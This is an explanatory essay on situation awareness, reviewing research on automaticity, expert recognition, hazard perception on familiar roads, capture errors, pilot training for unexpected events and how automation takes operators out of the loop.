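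Recognition is much less suited to judging whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile. An attacker has good reason to look harmless, and real attacks are rare. If the aircraft turns away after a warning, the crew may never find out whether it was an attacker or a civilian flight. Exercises provide feedback, but only about the kinds of opponent their designers thought of. The officers Kaempf and colleagues interviewed nevertheless assessed most situations by matching features. Experts' frequent use of recognition is therefore no evidence that it is reliable for the judgement they are making.

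The US Navy set up a research programme on tactical decision making in response to the *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that experienced officers in demanding simulated missions sometimes kept to their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. They also judged some aircraft by what similar ones had done. The researchers designed a display that lists the evidence for and against the current assessment, along with the assumptions it requires. Officers can still rely on recognition, but they can more easily see when the situation does not fit the pattern they recognised. Using an early version of the whole system, eight expert teams identified more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive action against imminent threats. The test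 could not show which of the system's several displays was responsible.

Driving is somewhere in between. Traffic is fairly regular, but drivers get inconsistent feedback on the hazards they miss, because most of these have no consequences. A prediction test could supply some of the missing feedback if the instructor played the rest of the film after each answer.

### Recognising at once and deliberating afterwards

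An expert can recognise a situation in a moment and then think hard about what to do. Fast recognition therefore differs from full automaticity, although the two can look alike and might seem the same under Logan's instance theory, in which people respond with remembered solutions. One of the commanders in Klein's study was called to a semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down over the supports of a road sign. Two of his crew were holding her. He knew at once that she needed a secure support, and he immediately thought of the standard equipment, a harness that fastens from the front.

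He imagined turning her over to put it on, but rejected this because it would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a rescue strap because it also fastened from the front, and he could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to the crew. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters use to attach themselves to ladders, which could go on from behind. All this took less than a minute. The recognition may well have been automatic, but the evaluation was controlled processing, and each imagined rescue would have occupied his working memory.

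The woman slipped through the ladder belt, which was made to fit firefighters in heavy coats, but a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that he could have used an ordinary rope. He had not thought of it because ropes were no longer standard rescue equipment. Although he had deliberated carefully, he had considered only the options that came to mind.

The naval figures are consistent with this. The officers usually acted without evaluating the option that came to mind, but in almost a fifth of the decisions they stopped to imagine the outcome. The decisions they did not evaluate may also have taken effort. Klein acknowledges that the recognition-primed model does not deal with attention or memory, so an officer who identified an aircraft at a glance could have been giving it full attention. Interviews about past incidents cannot show how much attention recognition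 takes. To find out, researchers have to give people a second task at the same time.

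## Does automaticity free attention for the situation?

Endsley and Jones describe automaticity as a possible way round the limits on attention that restrict SA. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Attention is limited, and SA requires it.
2. Consistent practice reduces the attention that a routine needs.
3. People can use the attention they save to perceive, comprehend and project.
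4. Operators do use it that way.

If all four premises are true, automaticity helps operators maintain SA. Each premise needs its own evidence. For example, an experiment could show that practised drivers have attention to spare without showing that they would direct it to the road.

### Attention or knowledge

Few psychologists dispute that attention is limited, and experience does not remove the limit. In *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience*, Robbins and Chapman cite a 2002 experiment in which both novice and experienced drivers were worse at spotting targets at the edge of their vision when there was a hazard where they were looking.

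Logan objects that beginners lack knowledge rather than attention. Logan also cites theorists who doubt that people have one general stock of attention. If people draw on separate resources, a driver who needs less of one for steering may not be able to use the surplus to understand the traffic.

Experienced drivers could have better SA without having saved any attention. They may look beneath a stopped bus simply because they know that feet can appear there. A difference in SA between novices and experienced drivers is weak evidence on its own that automaticity frees attention. Dickinson, Chekaluk and Irwin, in *Visual attention in novice drivers*, give the same two explanations for novices' poorer visual attention: attention guided by schemas, or a shortage of mental resources.

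Studies using film help separate the explanations, because viewers have nothing to steer and so automatic steering can give them no advantage. Experienced drivers still did better than novices in Crundall's hazard-prediction films. Underwood, Chapman and colleagues, in *Driving experience, attentional focusing, and the recall of recently inspected events*, also found that experienced drivers recalled more incidental events from videos of the road. Konstantopoulos, Chapman and Crundall, in *Exploring the ability to identify visual search differences*, attribute learners' narrow visual search partly to not knowing where and when to look, not just to mental load.

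Eye-movement studies also support this. Robbins and Chapman found 18 studies that compared novice and experienced drivers, and could combine results from 13 of them. Novices searched a narrower area from side to side, but the two groups did not differ overall in how long each look lasted. If practice mainly helped drivers process whatever was in front of them, we would expect experienced drivers to take shorter looks. The finding fits better with a difference in where drivers choose to look, although averaging over films, simulators and real roads may hide differences between those settings.

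Much of the argument holds even if Logan is right. He accepts that attention is necessary, and he expects some second tasks to become easier to combine with a practised one. A learner who changes gear by mentally reciting the steps must hold them in working memory, where they compete with the position of the cyclist ahead. A driver who no longer recites the steps avoids that conflict, whether one calls the result spare attention or a better method.

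But recognising a traffic situation also depends on memory, so it might still conflict with a routine that the driver performs from memory. If so, researchers would have to test whether practice helps SA for particular pairs of tasks.

### Changing gear

Writers on driving often use changing gear in a manual car as an example of an automatic skill. Shinar, Meir and Ben-Shoham (1998) tested this by measuring how well novice and experienced drivers detected and recalled road signs in a town centre where they had to change gear frequently. Some drove manual cars and others drove automatics. Novices in manual cars were significantly worse at detecting signs than novices in automatics. The type of gearbox made no such difference among the experienced drivers.

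Comparing novices in manual cars with novices in automatics gives better evidence than comparing novices with experienced drivers. Unless the two groups of novices differed in some other way, they knew about equally little about where to look for signs, so a lack of that knowledge cannot explain why those in manual cars missed more. Changing gear probably took attention they needed for the signs. Practice seems to free this attention for experienced drivers, as an automatic transmission does for novices.

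The result also supports the premise that people can use the saved attention for SA, at least at Level 1, because detecting a sign is perception. It is weaker evidence about whether the drivers understood the traffic around them. Experienced drivers showed no difference, but this does not prove that changing gear took none of their attention. They may have found the signs so easy to spot that losing a little attention did not measurably affect detection.

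Groeger and Clegg, in *Automaticity and driving*, doubt that changing gear is automatic. They analysed gear changes in real driving and found that changing up and changing down differed in variability. A driver's performance of one component did not predict performance of the others. Two components within a single gear change were correlated, but neither was related to the variance in the total time. If drivers changed gear as one fixed routine, its parts should vary together more than this. They concluded that the data gave little support to at least two theories of automaticity in driving.

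The two findings are compatible if the researchers were studying different properties. Shinar and colleagues tested how much attention changing gear takes away from detecting signs, while Groeger and Clegg examined how uniform the movements are. A practised driver may change gear differently for a steep hill than for a roundabout and need little attention for either. The study by Shinar and colleagues therefore bears more directly on whether automaticity frees attention.

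### Two tasks at once

In *Effects of Automatic Detection on Dynamic Decision Making*, Gonzalez and Thomas tested in the laboratory whether people do another task better when their search for targets is automatic. Seven students each completed six sessions of about three and a half hours. They memorised one or four characters and looked for them among symbols moving across a simulated radar screen. When they found a target, they read sensors that indicated its threat, armour and size, then chose whether to ignore it, use guns or fire a missile. The readings changed at random from target to target, so only the search could become automatic.

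The table gives the results of the first three sessions for the easiest searches (one character to remember and one on the screen) and the hardest (four of each).

| Search | Practice | Targets detected | Detection time | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | Consistent mapping | 98.7% | 0.79 s | 81.5% |
| Easiest | Varied mapping | 96.5% | 0.78 s | 75.7% |
| Hardest | Consistent mapping | 98.6% | 1.06 s | 75.8% |
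| Hardest | Varied mapping | 74.7% | 1.29 s | 53.2% |

Consistent mapping improved decisions, especially when the search was hard, possibly because people who found the target sooner had more time to read the sensors. But in the easiest condition, consistent mapping did not speed up the search, and decisions were still somewhat better. In the last three sessions, participants also had to count unusual tones as they worked. This made their decisions worse with varied mapping but had no detectable effect with consistent mapping, which suggests that consistent mapping left them with spare attention as well as time.

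The experiment had only seven participants, and the large difference in the hardest condition may be misleading. With varied mapping, the students missed a quarter of the targets. If a missed target counted as a wrong decision, the misses alone would account for most of the gap. The experiment also shared the design weakness of the first 1977 study by Schneider and Shiffrin, so the consistent search may have been easy because digits differ from letters rather than because of practice. This matters less for the premise that people can use spare attention, which would hold however the search became easy.

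Studies of drivers are less encouraging. *Effects of distraction and experience on situation awareness and simulated driving* (Kass, Cole and Stanny, 2007) compared 25 novices aged 14 to 16 with 26 experienced drivers aged 21 to 52. It measured SA with questions and a direction-following task, and counted infractions such as speeding, missed stop signs and collisions with pedestrians. The novices had lower SA and committed more infractions, but a hands-free phone conversation impaired both groups' driving by a similar amount. If automatic control had given the experienced drivers much spare attention, the conversation should have impaired their driving less.

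McKenna and Farrand (1999), in *The role of automaticity in driving*, tested whether experience benefits hazard perception itself, comparing 18 drivers with more than ten years' experience and 18 with less than three. The participants watched scenes from a driver's viewpoint and pressed a button when they detected a hazard, with and without a simple second task. The second task interfered with hazard perception in both groups, so even ten years of driving had not made it fully automatic. Because the participants were not controlling a car, the experiment could not show whether automaticity in steering leaves more attention for hazards.

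Drivers might instead need to practise driving and talking together. Cooper and Strayer, in *Effects of Simulator Practice and Real-World Experience on Cell-Phone–Related Driver Distraction*, recruited people who often or seldom used a phone in the car and gave them four 90-minute simulator sessions on successive days. Talking on the phone still impaired their driving after this practice. Cooper and Strayer contrast this result with a 2005 study in which 96 minutes of practice over five days eliminated the impairment. Conversation is unlikely to become automatic, because the same remark rarely calls for the same reply, but the two studies conflict, so the effect of this kind of practice remains uncertain.

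### What mental load harms and what it spares

Engstrom, Markkula and Victor (2017), in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, propose an explanation that fits most of these results. Their cognitive control hypothesis is that cognitive load impairs the parts of driving that rely on cognitive control but leaves automatic performance unaffected. Cognitive load here means the demands of a task that occupies the mind, such as a conversation, even if the driver's eyes stay on the road. Cognitive control is the deliberate management of tasks that are new or in which the same stimulus can require different responses. It therefore resembles what Shiffrin and Schneider call controlled processing.

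The researchers reviewed the experimental literature and found that cognitive load consistently impaired performance on tasks that were unpractised or inherently variable. It did not impair performance on well-practised, consistently mapped tasks, which sometimes improved under load.

When a car ahead gets rapidly closer, its image expands, an effect called looming. In another paper, Engstrom, Markkula and colleagues write that they know of no study with realistic stimuli in which cognitive load delayed braking in response to unexpected looming. Load does slow responses in the detection response task, an artificial test in which people respond to a simple signal while driving. Drivers have had years of consistent practice at braking for looming objects, but responding to an experimenter's signal is new to them.

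The hypothesis would also explain why removing the gear lever helped only novices, while a phone conversation impaired experienced drivers too. Experienced drivers change gear automatically, but predicting what a particular pedestrian will do remains a variable task because pedestrians behave differently. A conversation competes with that task.

On this view, the parts of driving that cognitive load spares mostly need little SA, while the parts it harms include much of comprehension and projection. At the bus stop, a driver on the phone might brake promptly once the pedestrian loomed in front of the car, but by then the danger would already have developed. A driver who had inferred from the feet beneath the bus that someone might step out would have braked earlier, and that inference is what the conversation is most likely to prevent. Good lane keeping and quick emergency braking are therefore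 poor signs that a driver has SA.

Engstrom and colleagues found their pattern partly by reinterpreting experiments whose results they already knew. This risks circularity, because a reviewer who sees that load did not impair a task may be inclined to call the task automatic. To avoid this, a researcher would have to classify tasks beforehand by how much people have practised them and how consistent they are. The braking results are a fairly good test, since most people would expect a distracted driver to brake late.

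### Where the spare attention goes

Experiments with a second task can show whether people have spare attention, but not how they would use it on their own, because the experimenter tells them what to do with it. A driver who can count tones without drifting out of lane has spare attention. On the way to work, nobody assigns the driver a second task, and automaticity does not give the driver a reason to look for hazards.

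Some evidence suggests that experienced drivers give the road more of their attention. They search more widely from side to side than novices, and *Detrimental effects of carryover of eye movement behaviour on hazard perception accuracy* reports that they adapt their search to how hazardous the road is, while novices do not. In *Effect of Driving Experience on Change Detection*, Mueller and Trick asked drivers to find changes in flickering road scenes and found that experienced drivers selected what to examine more efficiently. Mueller and Trick infer that these drivers may have more resources to spare for analysing the scene. But people in such studies know they are being observed, and usually know they are meant to look for something.

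Left to themselves, people often use automatic skills as a chance to think about something else. Logan describes driving to dinner while deep in conversation with a visiting scholar and arriving at the office instead of the restaurant. He also describes making coffee while planning dessert and being unable to say whether two or three scoops have gone into the pot. An observer would see only the coffee being made, but the person's thoughts have moved to something unrelated to the task, which psychologists call mind-wandering.

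These everyday illustrations do not show how often drivers' minds wander or how much SA they lose when it happens. But they are enough to refute the premise as a general rule, because practice freed some of the driver's attention, which then went to the guest. The same is true of the frequent phone users whom Cooper and Strayer recruited. Robbins and Chapman report that British police listed "failed to look properly" as a contributory factor in 39 per cent of reported crashes in 2017, more often than any other factor. Some of those drivers may have been overloaded rather than inattentive, so the figure does not show how many had attention to spare.

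Endsley and Jones write that a crew member with a low to moderate workload may have low SA and "not be working very hard to achieve higher SA". By this reasoning, making a routine easier protects SA when an operator would otherwise be overloaded. When the operator already has little to do, making the routine easier still may not improve SA, or may make it more tempting to think about something else. Automaticity should therefore help drivers most in a busy town centre, like the one in the gear-changing study, and least on an empty motorway.

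### Physical control and cognitive tasks

Endsley and Jones consider automaticity an advantage in physical control, such as flying with stick and rudder, but write that crews need to guard against it in cognitive tasks when the situation is critical. They reason that automatic processes make limited use of feedback, so an operator who interprets events automatically may miss something new. In an unusual situation, that operator may have lower SA and make later or worse decisions.

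The distinction works well for simple cases. Drivers can keep to a lane on a clear road with little thought, and *Driving without awareness* (Charlton and Starkey, 2011) found that speed and lane position quickly became less variable with practice. Judging whether a van is about to pull out is a different kind of task, and responding out of habit could cause a crash.

Many driving tasks combine physical control with judgement about the situation. *The Effect of Driver Cognitive Abilities and Distractions in Situation Awareness* (2016) uses an established division of driving into three levels: strategic (choosing a route), tactical (choosing a manoeuvre such as overtaking) and operational (actions such as braking and steering). The operational level involves more than Endsley and Jones's physical control, because a driver may need to recognise a hazard to know when to brake. The paper cites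 several studies in which drivers with better SA also performed better at this level. Groeger and Clegg likewise argue, from evidence on red-light violations, that approaching traffic signals is not an automatic task, although drivers have practised the pedal movements thousands of times.

The advice is also in tension with Endsley's own account of expertise. An expert who recognises a situation and recalls the script for it is performing automatically, or nearly so, by Logan's definition. A pilot who distrusted every such response would lose much of the advantage of experience. The advice makes more sense as a warning to check a recognised pattern against the present evidence, as the fire commanders did when they imagined carrying out a plan before ordering it.

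Telling operators to avoid automatic interpretation is unlikely to be enough if nothing in the situation prompts a second look. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants could not simply ignore their old targets after being told that these were now distractors. Borowsky, Shinar and colleagues suggest in *The relation between driving experience and recognition of road signs* that experience may also lead drivers to overlook signs in unexpected places.

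In driving, how consistent a task is probably offers a better guide than whether it is physical or cognitive. Recognising a red light is cognitive, but the light always means stop, so automatic recognition does little harm. Steering is physical, but the usual movement of the wheel may have an unusual result on ice. However, a driver may have to pay attention to a situation to discover that it is an exception.

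McKenna and Farrand's experiment suggests that hazard perception still needs attention after ten years of driving. If so, drivers who stop attending to traffic because the rest of driving feels so easy may be a bigger problem than drivers who interpret it automatically. Automatic control frees attention for maintaining SA, but drivers may not use it that way. Two drivers may steer past the bus equally smoothly when only one is looking for feet beneath it, and an observer could not tell which one unless a pedestrian stepped out.

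## What automatic skill misses when the environment changes

A driver gets home from work and remembers almost nothing of the trip. Yet the driver stopped at the red lights, slowed down behind braking traffic and took the right turns. Either the driver had situation awareness at the time and has since forgotten it, or the driver drove without it.

### A drive that leaves no memory

Endsley accepts that automaticity can bypass awareness, so that a stimulus leads directly to a response. But she thinks people are usually aware of the situation at the time and cannot recall it later. On her account, the commuter gives the road enough attention to pick up critical cues, such as brake lights, but not enough to remember the trip. She follows James Reason, who argued that even automatic activity needs a little attention to bring in the right schemas at the right time and hold back the wrong ones.

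Endsley also distinguishes knowing what one responded to from knowing how one arrived at the response. Experts often know only the first, and when asked for their reasons, they tend to construct a plausible explanation. A driver who cannot say why they slowed down near a bus may still have been aware of the bus.

Gugerty (1997), in *Situation awareness during driving*, tested whether drivers have implicit knowledge of the cars around them, that is, knowledge that affects their behaviour but that they cannot report. People drove in a simulator, and Gugerty measured how well they recalled the positions of other cars and how well they responded to those cars. The two measures were positively correlated, and Gugerty concluded that the knowledge was largely explicit. If implicit knowledge mattered much, drivers should often have responded well to cars they could not recall. Participants also remembered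 potentially hazardous cars more accurately when driving than when watching as passengers.

These results support Endsley, but they are weaker evidence about the commuter. People in a traffic experiment are probably attending to the traffic, and the simulated road is new to them, not routine. A positive correlation also does not rule out some implicit knowledge, since a driver may do well on both measures for different reasons.

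On familiar routes, however, drivers obeyed a diversion sign on a motorway, and pedestrians avoided a signboard on the pavement, without remembering it immediately afterwards, according to the University of Groningen's *In traffic we see more than we think* (2021). Harms (2020), in *Information along familiar routes*, argues that researchers should therefore examine what road users do, not only what they report.

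The Groningen results do not prove that people were unaware of the signs when they passed them. A driver could have been briefly aware of the diversion sign and forgotten it by the first question, since poorly attended items can fade from memory within seconds. In *Explicit or implicit situation awareness?*, Lo, Sehic and colleagues (2016) found fairly low SAGAT scores among working train traffic controllers, which either forgetting or implicit knowledge might explain.

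How well drivers report details is also a poor guide to the higher levels of SA. *Expert Drivers and Situational Awareness* (2017) compared paramedics with other drivers. The paramedics were worse at reporting simple features, such as the presence of a blue car, but better at understanding the situation and predicting what would happen.

The commuter therefore probably had some SA, at least of the traffic lights and the cars ahead. An uneventful trip cannot show how much more the commuter knew, because the usual responses happened to suit every situation.

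### Three hazards and three kinds of change

Endsley raises three concerns about automatic processing. First, operators may fail to combine information in a new way. A commuter who passes a broken-down bus and, a minute later, people walking along the verge might steer round both without inferring that more passengers could be on the road ahead. Second, operators may respond poorly to a novel event, such as a loose horse on a motorway, because they have no practised response to it. Third, they may make errors when a learned pattern has to change, as when a one-way street becomes two-way.

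Martens (2004), in *Stimuli fixation and manual response as a function of expectancies*, calls this way of processing information very economical, but adequate only if the person's expectations are correct. Expectations can become incorrect in several ways, which leave different parts of a driver's knowledge intact:

- In a rare event, such as a child running out on a quiet street, the rules are the same as ever and braking is still the right response. The driver only has to notice in time.
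- When the rules change, as when a council reverses the priority at a junction, the practised response becomes the wrong one.
- When the machine changes, as when a software update alters how a car behaves, the road and its rules stay the same but the driver's mental model of the car is out of date.

### Three months on a simulated road

Charlton and Starkey (2012), in *Does Familiarity breed inattention?*, gave people a driving routine and then altered it. In 20 sessions over three months, 29 people drove the same simulated 24-kilometre rural road. They had to sound the horn and name anything they noticed that was interesting, unusual or hazardous, as well as any Volkswagen Beetle. A control group of 30 attended one session.

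By the fifth or sixth session, participants were saying, unprompted, that they were "zoning out" or "going on autopilot". In two later sessions, the researchers removed the landmarks and changed the trees but kept every bend. Participants then rated the driving at least as difficult as in their first session. Since the steering was the same, the ease they had felt must have depended largely on the familiar look of the road.

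In sessions 3, 12 and 19, the researchers changed the road without warning. The table shows how many participants reported some of the changes.

| Change | Session 3 | Session 12 | Session 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centreline missing for 160 m | 83% | 88% | 92% |
| Edge lines missing for 160 m | 48% | 69% | 83% |
| Three white dots across the lane | 21% | 23% | 29% |
| Oncoming police car | 62% | 69% | 63% |
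| New warning sign (horse and rider, then children, then pedestrians) | 41% | 35% | 21% |

Nobody reported that a large farm silo had disappeared. When the wording on a direction sign changed from English to German, one participant reported it in session 12 and another in session 19. In the control group, 63 per cent reported the pedestrian sign, three times the rate among the practised drivers, but only 34 per cent reported the police car.

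Practice helped most with the lines that drivers use to steer. Participants also reported the missing centreline earlier, at an average of about 20 metres before the gap in session 19, compared with 7 metres in session 3. At 100 kilometres an hour, the difference is about half a second. They also got much better at spotting Beetles, which they reported from about 44 metres away in the fifth session and from nearly 200 metres by the second drive of the tenth.

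Charlton and Starkey explain the pattern with their tandem model, in which driving depends on two linked processes. A conscious operating process handles whatever needs deliberate thought, while an unconscious monitoring process continuously compares the scene with memories of earlier driving. When the scene matches those memories, the monitoring process can handle most of the task alone. Practice tunes it to cues that matter for steering and to cues the driver has often practised detecting, but not to silos or most signs. Only one participant ever reported that the dashed centreline had become solid. A solid line guides steering as well as a dashed one, but on many roads the difference shows where drivers may overtake.

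The participants may sometimes have seen a new sign and not thought it worth reporting after so many sessions. Boredom cannot explain everything, though, because they reported the missing lines more often over time. They may have improved because the same lines disappeared in all three sessions and they learned to expect the change. The comparison with the control group is also imperfect, because everything on the road was new to those drivers.

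### Rare events on familiar routes

Knowing a route well can make drivers slower to notice hazards. In Yanko and Spalek's *Route familiarity breeds inattention* (2013), people followed another car along a simulated route that was either familiar or unfamiliar to them. The car ahead braked at random places, and pedestrians sometimes headed for the road. Drivers who knew the route followed more closely and noticed the pedestrians later. When a second experiment kept the following distance constant, drivers who knew the route were slower to respond both to the braking car and to events at the side of the road.

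In a third experiment, the researchers made the drivers concentrate on driving, and all these differences disappeared, so the drivers could still respond quickly after practice. They probably had attention to spare on the familiar route and were using it to think about something else. This is more direct evidence than Logan's everyday examples that drivers do not always maintain SA with the attention they save.

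Yanko and Spalek (2014), in *Driving With the Wandering Mind*, tested the effect of mind-wandering separately by interrupting drivers at random moments to ask what they were thinking about. When their minds had been wandering, drivers had responded more slowly to sudden events, driven faster and kept closer to the car ahead. The researchers did not control when minds wandered, so an undemanding stretch of road might have encouraged both the wandering and the speed. But these effects resemble those of driving on a familiar route, so mind-wandering probably explains the earlier results.

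The slower braking is hard to reconcile with Engstrom and colleagues' claim that mental load does not delay the practised response to a looming car. Perhaps attentive drivers react to the brake lights, before the car ahead begins to loom, and inattentive drivers miss this earlier cue.

*Route familiarity and visual attention* recorded the eye movements of a driving instructor who drove the same route on real roads 28 times. As the drives accumulated, the instructor spent more time looking away from the road on all five sections of the route, and less time looking at the parts of the road ahead that mattered for safety on four of them. One driver cannot represent drivers in general, but an instructor who knows that a researcher is recording their eye movements should be more careful than most.

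### Changed rules

Concentrating is less certain to help when the rules have changed, because a driver may look straight at the new information and still act on the old. In *Do familiarity and expectations change perception?*, Martens and Fox had people drive the same simulated route repeatedly over five days. The drivers' glances at the traffic signs became shorter, yet they remembered the signs better. On the last drive, they had to give way at a junction where they had always had priority. The drivers glanced at the sign showing the new priority, but only two of the 12 showed any response.

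Their good memory for the signs may have contributed to the failure. A driver who knows what a sign says needs only a glance to confirm that it is there, and may not notice in that glance that the wording has changed. In Endsley's model, the driver has filled in the sign's meaning with a default value.

Twelve drivers are a small sample, but other experiments had similar results. In *The failure to respond to changes in the road environment*, several drivers failed to respond when a normal road became a no-entry road. *The Danger of Incorrect Expectations In Driving*, which summarises studies of 250 experienced drivers, also describes people who looked at the changed information but did not respond.

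Looking longer at traffic signs seems to help people notice changes to them. In *Change detection in traffic*, Martens showed 131 people films of six drives around the same block and asked them to find a change from one drive to the next. Those who looked longer at signs in general were more likely to notice when one changed. They may simply have been more careful, so the result does not show that making drivers look longer would have the same effect.

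Drivers can also miss changes on signs that are designed to change. Harms and Brookhuis (2016), in *Dynamic traffic management on a familiar road*, found that only 41.7 per cent of participants were aware that a variable speed limit had gone up. Missing an increase is fairly harmless, but a driver who missed a reduction would be speeding without knowing it. Harms therefore warns against assuming that road users who don't comply with such signs are unwilling to.

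If drivers can look at a new sign without taking it in, a council that reverses the priority at a junction should not rely on the sign alone. Charlton and Starkey recommend putting important cues where drivers are most likely to detect them, such as in road markings. Their results also suggest temporarily changing how the whole junction looks, since participants found driving demanding again once the road no longer looked familiar.

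### Capture errors and changed machines

Even people who know about a change may not act on it. In a capture error, a habit takes over a similar task, as when Logan set out for dinner but drove to the office. Norman and Shallice's (1980) account of how people control their actions, in *Attention to Action*, can explain such errors.

In Norman and Shallice's account, a stored schema controls each practised action. (These schemas are closer to what Endsley calls scripts.) A schema becomes active when a larger plan requires it or when the surroundings match its trigger conditions, and it takes control of action once its activation passes a threshold. If several schemas are active at once, they compete through contention scheduling, which needs no deliberate attention. A supervisory attentional system can influence the competition by raising or lowering the activation of individual schemas.

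Suppose a driver on the way to a restaurant reaches a junction where the office is to the left and the restaurant to the right. The junction strongly matches the triggers for the usual left turn, so that schema has 8 units of activation (the numbers here are invented). The right turn has 5 units, which is below the threshold of 6, so the driver turns left. If the driver thinks of the restaurant while approaching the junction, attention might add 4 units to the right turn, bringing it to 9, and the driver would turn right. A driver can therefore follow a habit despite knowing that the destination is the other way.

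Norman and Shallice argue that people need attention mainly to start an action rather than to carry it out. The driver could therefore talk for most of the journey without going wrong, as long as the conversation paused at the junction. They expect people to need supervisory attention for actions that are novel, poorly learned or dangerous, or that depend on planning. But a driver has to recognise that one of these conditions applies, and a familiar junction looks the same even when today's trip is different.

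A software update can create the same problem without changing anything outside the car. Suppose a car used to slow down by itself before sharp bends but no longer does after an update. A sharp bend still triggers the driver's habit of letting the car control the speed. Reading about the update that morning may not prevent this, since Shiffrin and Schneider's participants could not ignore their old targets even after being told of the reversal.

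A practised action can persist in a machine where it has a different effect. In Charlton and Starkey's simulator, participants sounded the horn by moving the headlight control whenever they saw a Beetle. Several said that they later flashed their headlights, or found themselves reaching for them, when they saw a Beetle while driving their own cars. The researchers did not count these incidents, and nobody had updated the participants' cars, so this is only indirect evidence about updates.

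### Familiar solutions and false pictures

People making capture errors are usually not thinking about the choice, but people can also stay with a familiar solution while trying to find a better one. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave expert chess players a position in which they could force checkmate with a well-known five-move pattern or a less familiar three-move one. The players who found the familiar solution said they were looking for a faster one, but their eye movements showed that they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

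When the researchers altered the position so that the familiar solution no longer worked, players could find the shorter one, so they had the skill to find it. In the original position, the familiar pattern kept directing their attention even after they had decided to look elsewhere. An operator who has already explained an alarm could likewise keep checking the instruments related to that explanation while sincerely believing that they are considering alternatives.

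Debra Jones (1997) studied how air traffic controllers discover that their picture of a situation is wrong. The controllers started with a false picture, and Jones then gave them cues that contradicted it. Only 35 per cent of the cues exposed the error. The most effective cue was the absence of an expected event, which exposed the error 56 per cent of the time. For instance, a controller who expects an aircraft to turn may become suspicious when it flies straight.

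Endsley's model suggests why the absence of an expected event can be so informative. Operators compare what they observe with what they projected, so when a predicted event fails to happen, they can tell that something in their understanding of the situation is wrong. An unexpected event may be easier to explain away, because many things can happen that nobody predicted. Operators need Level 3 SA to benefit from an absence, because they can only notice that an event is missing if they expected it.

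Charlton and Starkey's results also suggest that people notice an absence when they are using the missing thing. On a familiar road, almost everyone had noticed the missing centreline by the last test, but nobody noticed the missing silo. For the driver after the software update, the main cue is that the car fails to slow down before the bend. A driver who was counting on the car to slow down might notice at once, but one who had stopped thinking about its speed might not. Even the most effective kind of cue in Jones's study failed 44 per cent of the time.

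### Training for change

Varied practice should help with rare events, just as landing at many airports should prepare a trainee pilot for an unfamiliar runway. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) examined what happens without such variety by presenting 18 airline pilots with three emergencies that regularly appear in their training. When an emergency came in the usual way, the pilots responded appropriately and similarly. When the same emergency came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly between pilots. The pilots had practised the response many times but had had little practice recognising when they needed it.

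In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) had ten pilots practise dealing with control failures in an unpredictable and varied order, while another ten practised the same failures predictably. The first group took longer to identify the failures during training but performed better in a surprise test afterwards, so judging the two methods by performance during training would have favoured the worse one. With only ten pilots in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

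Varied practice makes automaticity harder to develop, because automaticity depends on consistency. Instructors should therefore vary only what varies in the job. A learner driver, for example, gains nothing from practising exceptions to a red light. But pedestrians can appear in different places, so a learner who always meets them at the same crossing learns a false pattern.

Drivers can learn to detect a fairly uncommon target with little effort. Each drive included only one Beetle among roughly 25 oncoming vehicles, yet by the third session at least 90 per cent of participants were detecting both of that day's Beetles. Charlton and Starkey take this as a reason to train drivers to detect hazards in the same way. Detecting hazards is harder to practise, though, because they take many forms and a driver may go for years without meeting a particular one. The participants had also been told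 to look for Beetles in every session, but not for the police car, and their detection of the police car did not improve.

Rare-event training is less useful when rules or machines change. An instructor can prepare a driver for pedestrians in general, but cannot know which junction the council will alter or what the next software update will do, so the driver needs practice after the change. A short drive with the updated system, including bends where it now behaves differently, should help more than an on-screen message, though old habits may still return for a while.

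None of this training ensures that drivers will be paying attention when the rare event happens. In Yanko and Spalek's third experiment, getting drivers to concentrate removed the disadvantage of a familiar route. Yanko, in *The effects of route-familiarity and mind wandering on driving behaviour*, also tested whether drivers would do better if they were more aware of being monitored, and the results again suggested that mind-wandering caused the disadvantage. But these drivers had to concentrate only during an experiment, whereas a commuter would have to do so every day on a road where almost nothing happens.

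## How automation weakens the operator's awareness

A commuter on a familiar road still has to steer and brake while thinking about something else. If a machine takes over those tasks, the commuter only has to watch for anything unusual, a task that drivers on familiar routes tend to neglect. Like automaticity, automation frees an operator's attention, but it also takes away the practice and the contact with the process that come from controlling it.

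An operator controlling a process works in a loop of acting, seeing the effect and adjusting the next action. Operators who have stopped controlling the process and following it closely are out of the loop, so they detect and correct problems late. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, associate this state with operators missing changes, trusting the automation too much, and losing SA and manual skill.

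In one example, a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not know anything was wrong until it stopped compensating. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by counteracting its effects, so that operators see no trend until it is too late to correct. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

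### Vigilance, feedback and passive processing

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) gives three reasons situation awareness declines: people watch less carefully, get different feedback, and process information passively.

People are poor at watching for something that rarely happens. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. People in vigilance experiments usually miss more signals as the watch goes on, but not all of them, so her conclusion that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" is too strong. Still, operators will be least alert to faults that occur late in a shift. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine,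 Mulatti and Biondi, 2024) reviews simulator studies that found similar declines in drivers supervising automation.

Some employers require operators to keep a log of the readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. In the Detroit crash, an automatic system should have warned the crew that they had not set the flaps for take-off, but it did not work. According to Kaber and Endsley, the crew relied on it and did not check the flaps themselves.

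A pilot flying the 747 by hand would have had to push harder and harder on the controls to keep it straight, and would probably have wondered why. The autopilot made the same corrections without giving the pilot that feedback.

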